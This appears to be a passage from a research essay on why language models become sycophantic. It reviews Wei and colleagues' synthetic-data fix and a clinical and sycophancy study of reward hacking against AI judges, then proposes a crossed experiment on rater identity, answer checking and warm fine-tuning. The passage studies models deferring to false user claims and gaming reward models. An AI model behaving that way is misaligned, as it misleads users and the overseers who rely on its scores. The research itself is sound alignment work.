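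The researchers mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained four sizes of Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned model, on the mixture for another 1,000 steps. The models then repeated the user's view 4.7–10.0% less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. The researchers also tested plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, the larger models rejected these sums almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected the sums almost every time in both cases, but the smallest model accepted all of them.

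For each model, the researchers found it essential to remove every claim that the model couldn't already judge correctly without the professor's opinion. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums. If a model can't tell whether the claims are true, and the correct answers sometimes agree with the professor and sometimes don't, it can only learn to guess.

Three explanations predict that this treatment should work. On the testimony account, the model learns from the data that users are equally likely to make a claim whether it is true or false, so the claim should no longer affect its answer. On the persona account, an assistant that contradicts a professor is more likely to be the honest expert than the flatterer. If earlier ratings had taught the model to agree, the new examples would train that habit away.

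Papadatos and Freedman report that sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on the questions about language research but didn't improve on politics or philosophy. That is compatible with Wei and colleagues' own figures, since a 20% fall on one of three question sets averages to about 7% across all three. The synthetic prompts, which feature professors of linguistics, closely resemble the language-research questions, and the false sums came in the same format. If training had given the model a more independent character, sycophancy should have fallen on politics too, so the narrow effect looks more like a rule learned for one kind of prompt.

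Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the models would still agree with a user who was right about a sum, because the models couldn't reliably recognize correct sums. The treatment may therefore have reduced useful updating, as zeroing weights did in the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad.

### Giving the judge some true labels

Liang and colleagues' study of shoppers showed the effect of letting raters learn the outcome before they rate. A related idea is to pay experts to check a small number of replies, then use their verdicts to correct a cheap AI judge before training against it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) examines which replies the experts should check.

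Experts who check a sample of the starting model's replies can miss the problem. Suppose the model writes an extravagantly flattering reply once in 1,000 times, and the judge scores such replies 2 points too high. If the experts check 200 replies, there is an 82% chance that none of them is a flattering one. In that case the judge's error remains, and training at a pressure of 5 raises the share of flattering replies to about 96%.

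Dandapanthula and colleagues instead draw replies largely from a model already optimized against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on the rarer ones. They call this envelope sampling. On both clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, in which training raises the judge's score without improving true quality. Correcting it with samples from the starting model did not.

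In the sycophancy task, truthful labels helped only when they covered the replies that optimization would favour. This fits over-optimization best, but a judge could learn the same error from raters who missed the truth. The result also complicates tests of partial observability, because letting raters check answers may seem to make no difference if they check the wrong replies.

### An experiment that crosses the causes

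These studies each change one thing, but they use different models, tests and amounts of optimization, so nobody can compare the sizes of their effects. They also leave out the most basic question about human ratings, which is whether it matters who gives them. One experiment could cover these gaps by crossing three factors:

- the person who labels a reply is either the author of the prompt or an independent rater
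- raters either can or cannot check the answer
- fine-tuning uses either neutral or warm example replies.

All eight combinations should start from the same base model of about 7 billion parameters, saved before its developers added any instruction-style text to its training data. Two copies are trained on the same few thousand conversations, one with replies written by people and the other with those replies edited by people to sound warmer without changing their content. Using people instead of GPT-4o keeps the habits of an approval-trained assistant out of the data.

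Before rating anything, each participant reads a list of true and false claims and says how likely each one is to be true. Sharma and colleagues' 266 misconceptions would supply many of the false claims. Participants then write messages about claims they believe, because someone who has to invent a false belief has no stake in it. They also ask for comments on their own work, state political opinions and describe personal disputes. For each message, the researchers take one reply that sides with the user and one that doesn't, and both the participant who wrote the message and a stranger choose between them.

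For a random half of the messages, both raters get a search engine and enough time to use it. When the message is about a piece of work, they get an expert's assessment instead, and when it is about a dispute, they get the other person's account, which means recruiting both parties. Political opinions serve as a placebo because there is nothing to look up. If checking also changes the ratings of those messages, something other than information is responsible.

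These labels train four reward models, one for each combination of rater and checking, all built from the same base model. Each reward model then selects among replies from both the neutral and the warm copy, which gives eight experimental arms from four sets of labels. The researchers vary the selection pressure by using best-of-N selection at N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, where N = 1 is each copy's baseline before approval has any influence. They would then run reinforcement learning at two values of β to detect habits that spread between prompts. At every level of pressure, they measure all five forms of sycophancy on new topics, with and without the user's cue.

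| Explanation | Authors label instead of strangers | Raters can check | Warm examples, at N = 1 | N rises from 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-matching | More opinion mimicry and answer deference | Less answer deference, if raters accept what they find | No change | Rises from the start |
| Wish to be kind to the user | No change, or more if being corrected is unpleasant | No change | No change | Rises from the start |
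| Partial observability | Less social validation, as authors know what they left out | Less answer deference and social validation | No change | Rises from the start, mainly where raters couldn't check |
| Over-optimization | No particular change | No particular change | No change | Rises late, mostly as praise and sympathy |
| Persona | No particular change | No particular change | All five forms rise | Forms rise or fall together |
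| Testimony | No change | No change | No change | No change; answer deference is already there at N = 1 |

Testing the factors in combination also answers questions that separate experiments can't. If authors favour agreement more than strangers do, for instance, giving raters a search engine distinguishes mistaken authors, whose extra preference should disappear, from authors who just like being agreed with. The survey of beliefs also lets us compare strangers who share the author's misconception with strangers who don't.

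The analysis has to use odds instead of percentage points, or it will find interactions that aren't there. Suppose the neutral copy endorses false claims 10% of the time and the warm copy 20%. If the same reward model multiplies both copies' odds by 7.6, the rates rise to 46% and 65%. The gap has grown from 10 points to about 20, which looks as though warmth and ratings reinforce each other. But the warm copy's odds are still 2.25 times the neutral copy's, as they were before.

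### Could anyone run it?

These experiments are computationally feasible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have already done 40 reinforcement-learning runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, and Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned most of their open models on two graphics processors. A 3-billion-parameter model might be a poor choice, though, because the smallest model in Wei and colleagues' experiment did not learn what it was meant to learn.

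Small effects are a bigger obstacle. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested each model on 3,328 messages. At that sample size, the difference between two rates near 38% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points if the models' errors are independent, so a true effect of 1 point could not be reliably distinguished from chance. Testing both models on the same messages helps, but each training condition would still need several runs to show how much results vary by chance.

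*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a shift in the rater's own state can bias preferences independently of what the user believes. If the people who wrote the messages did their rating in one sitting and strangers did theirs in another, such a shift could be mistaken for an effect of authorship. Having every participant label both their own messages and other people's, in random order, would guard against this.

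Before anyone trained a model, the labels would be enough to test the author-coupling conjecture's premise, that people favour agreement more when they are rating replies to themselves. Suppose people rating replies to their own messages pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time and strangers 55%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 1,530 pairs for each kind of rater, so the four labelling conditions need roughly 6,100 labels on 3,060 messages. If each participant believes a dozen of the false claims on the list, 255 participants could write all the messages. At one minute for an unchecked choice and five for a checked one, the rating would take about 300 hours. The reward models would need several thousand more comparisons on ordinary prompts, given Gao and colleagues' results with small datasets, but all four could share those.
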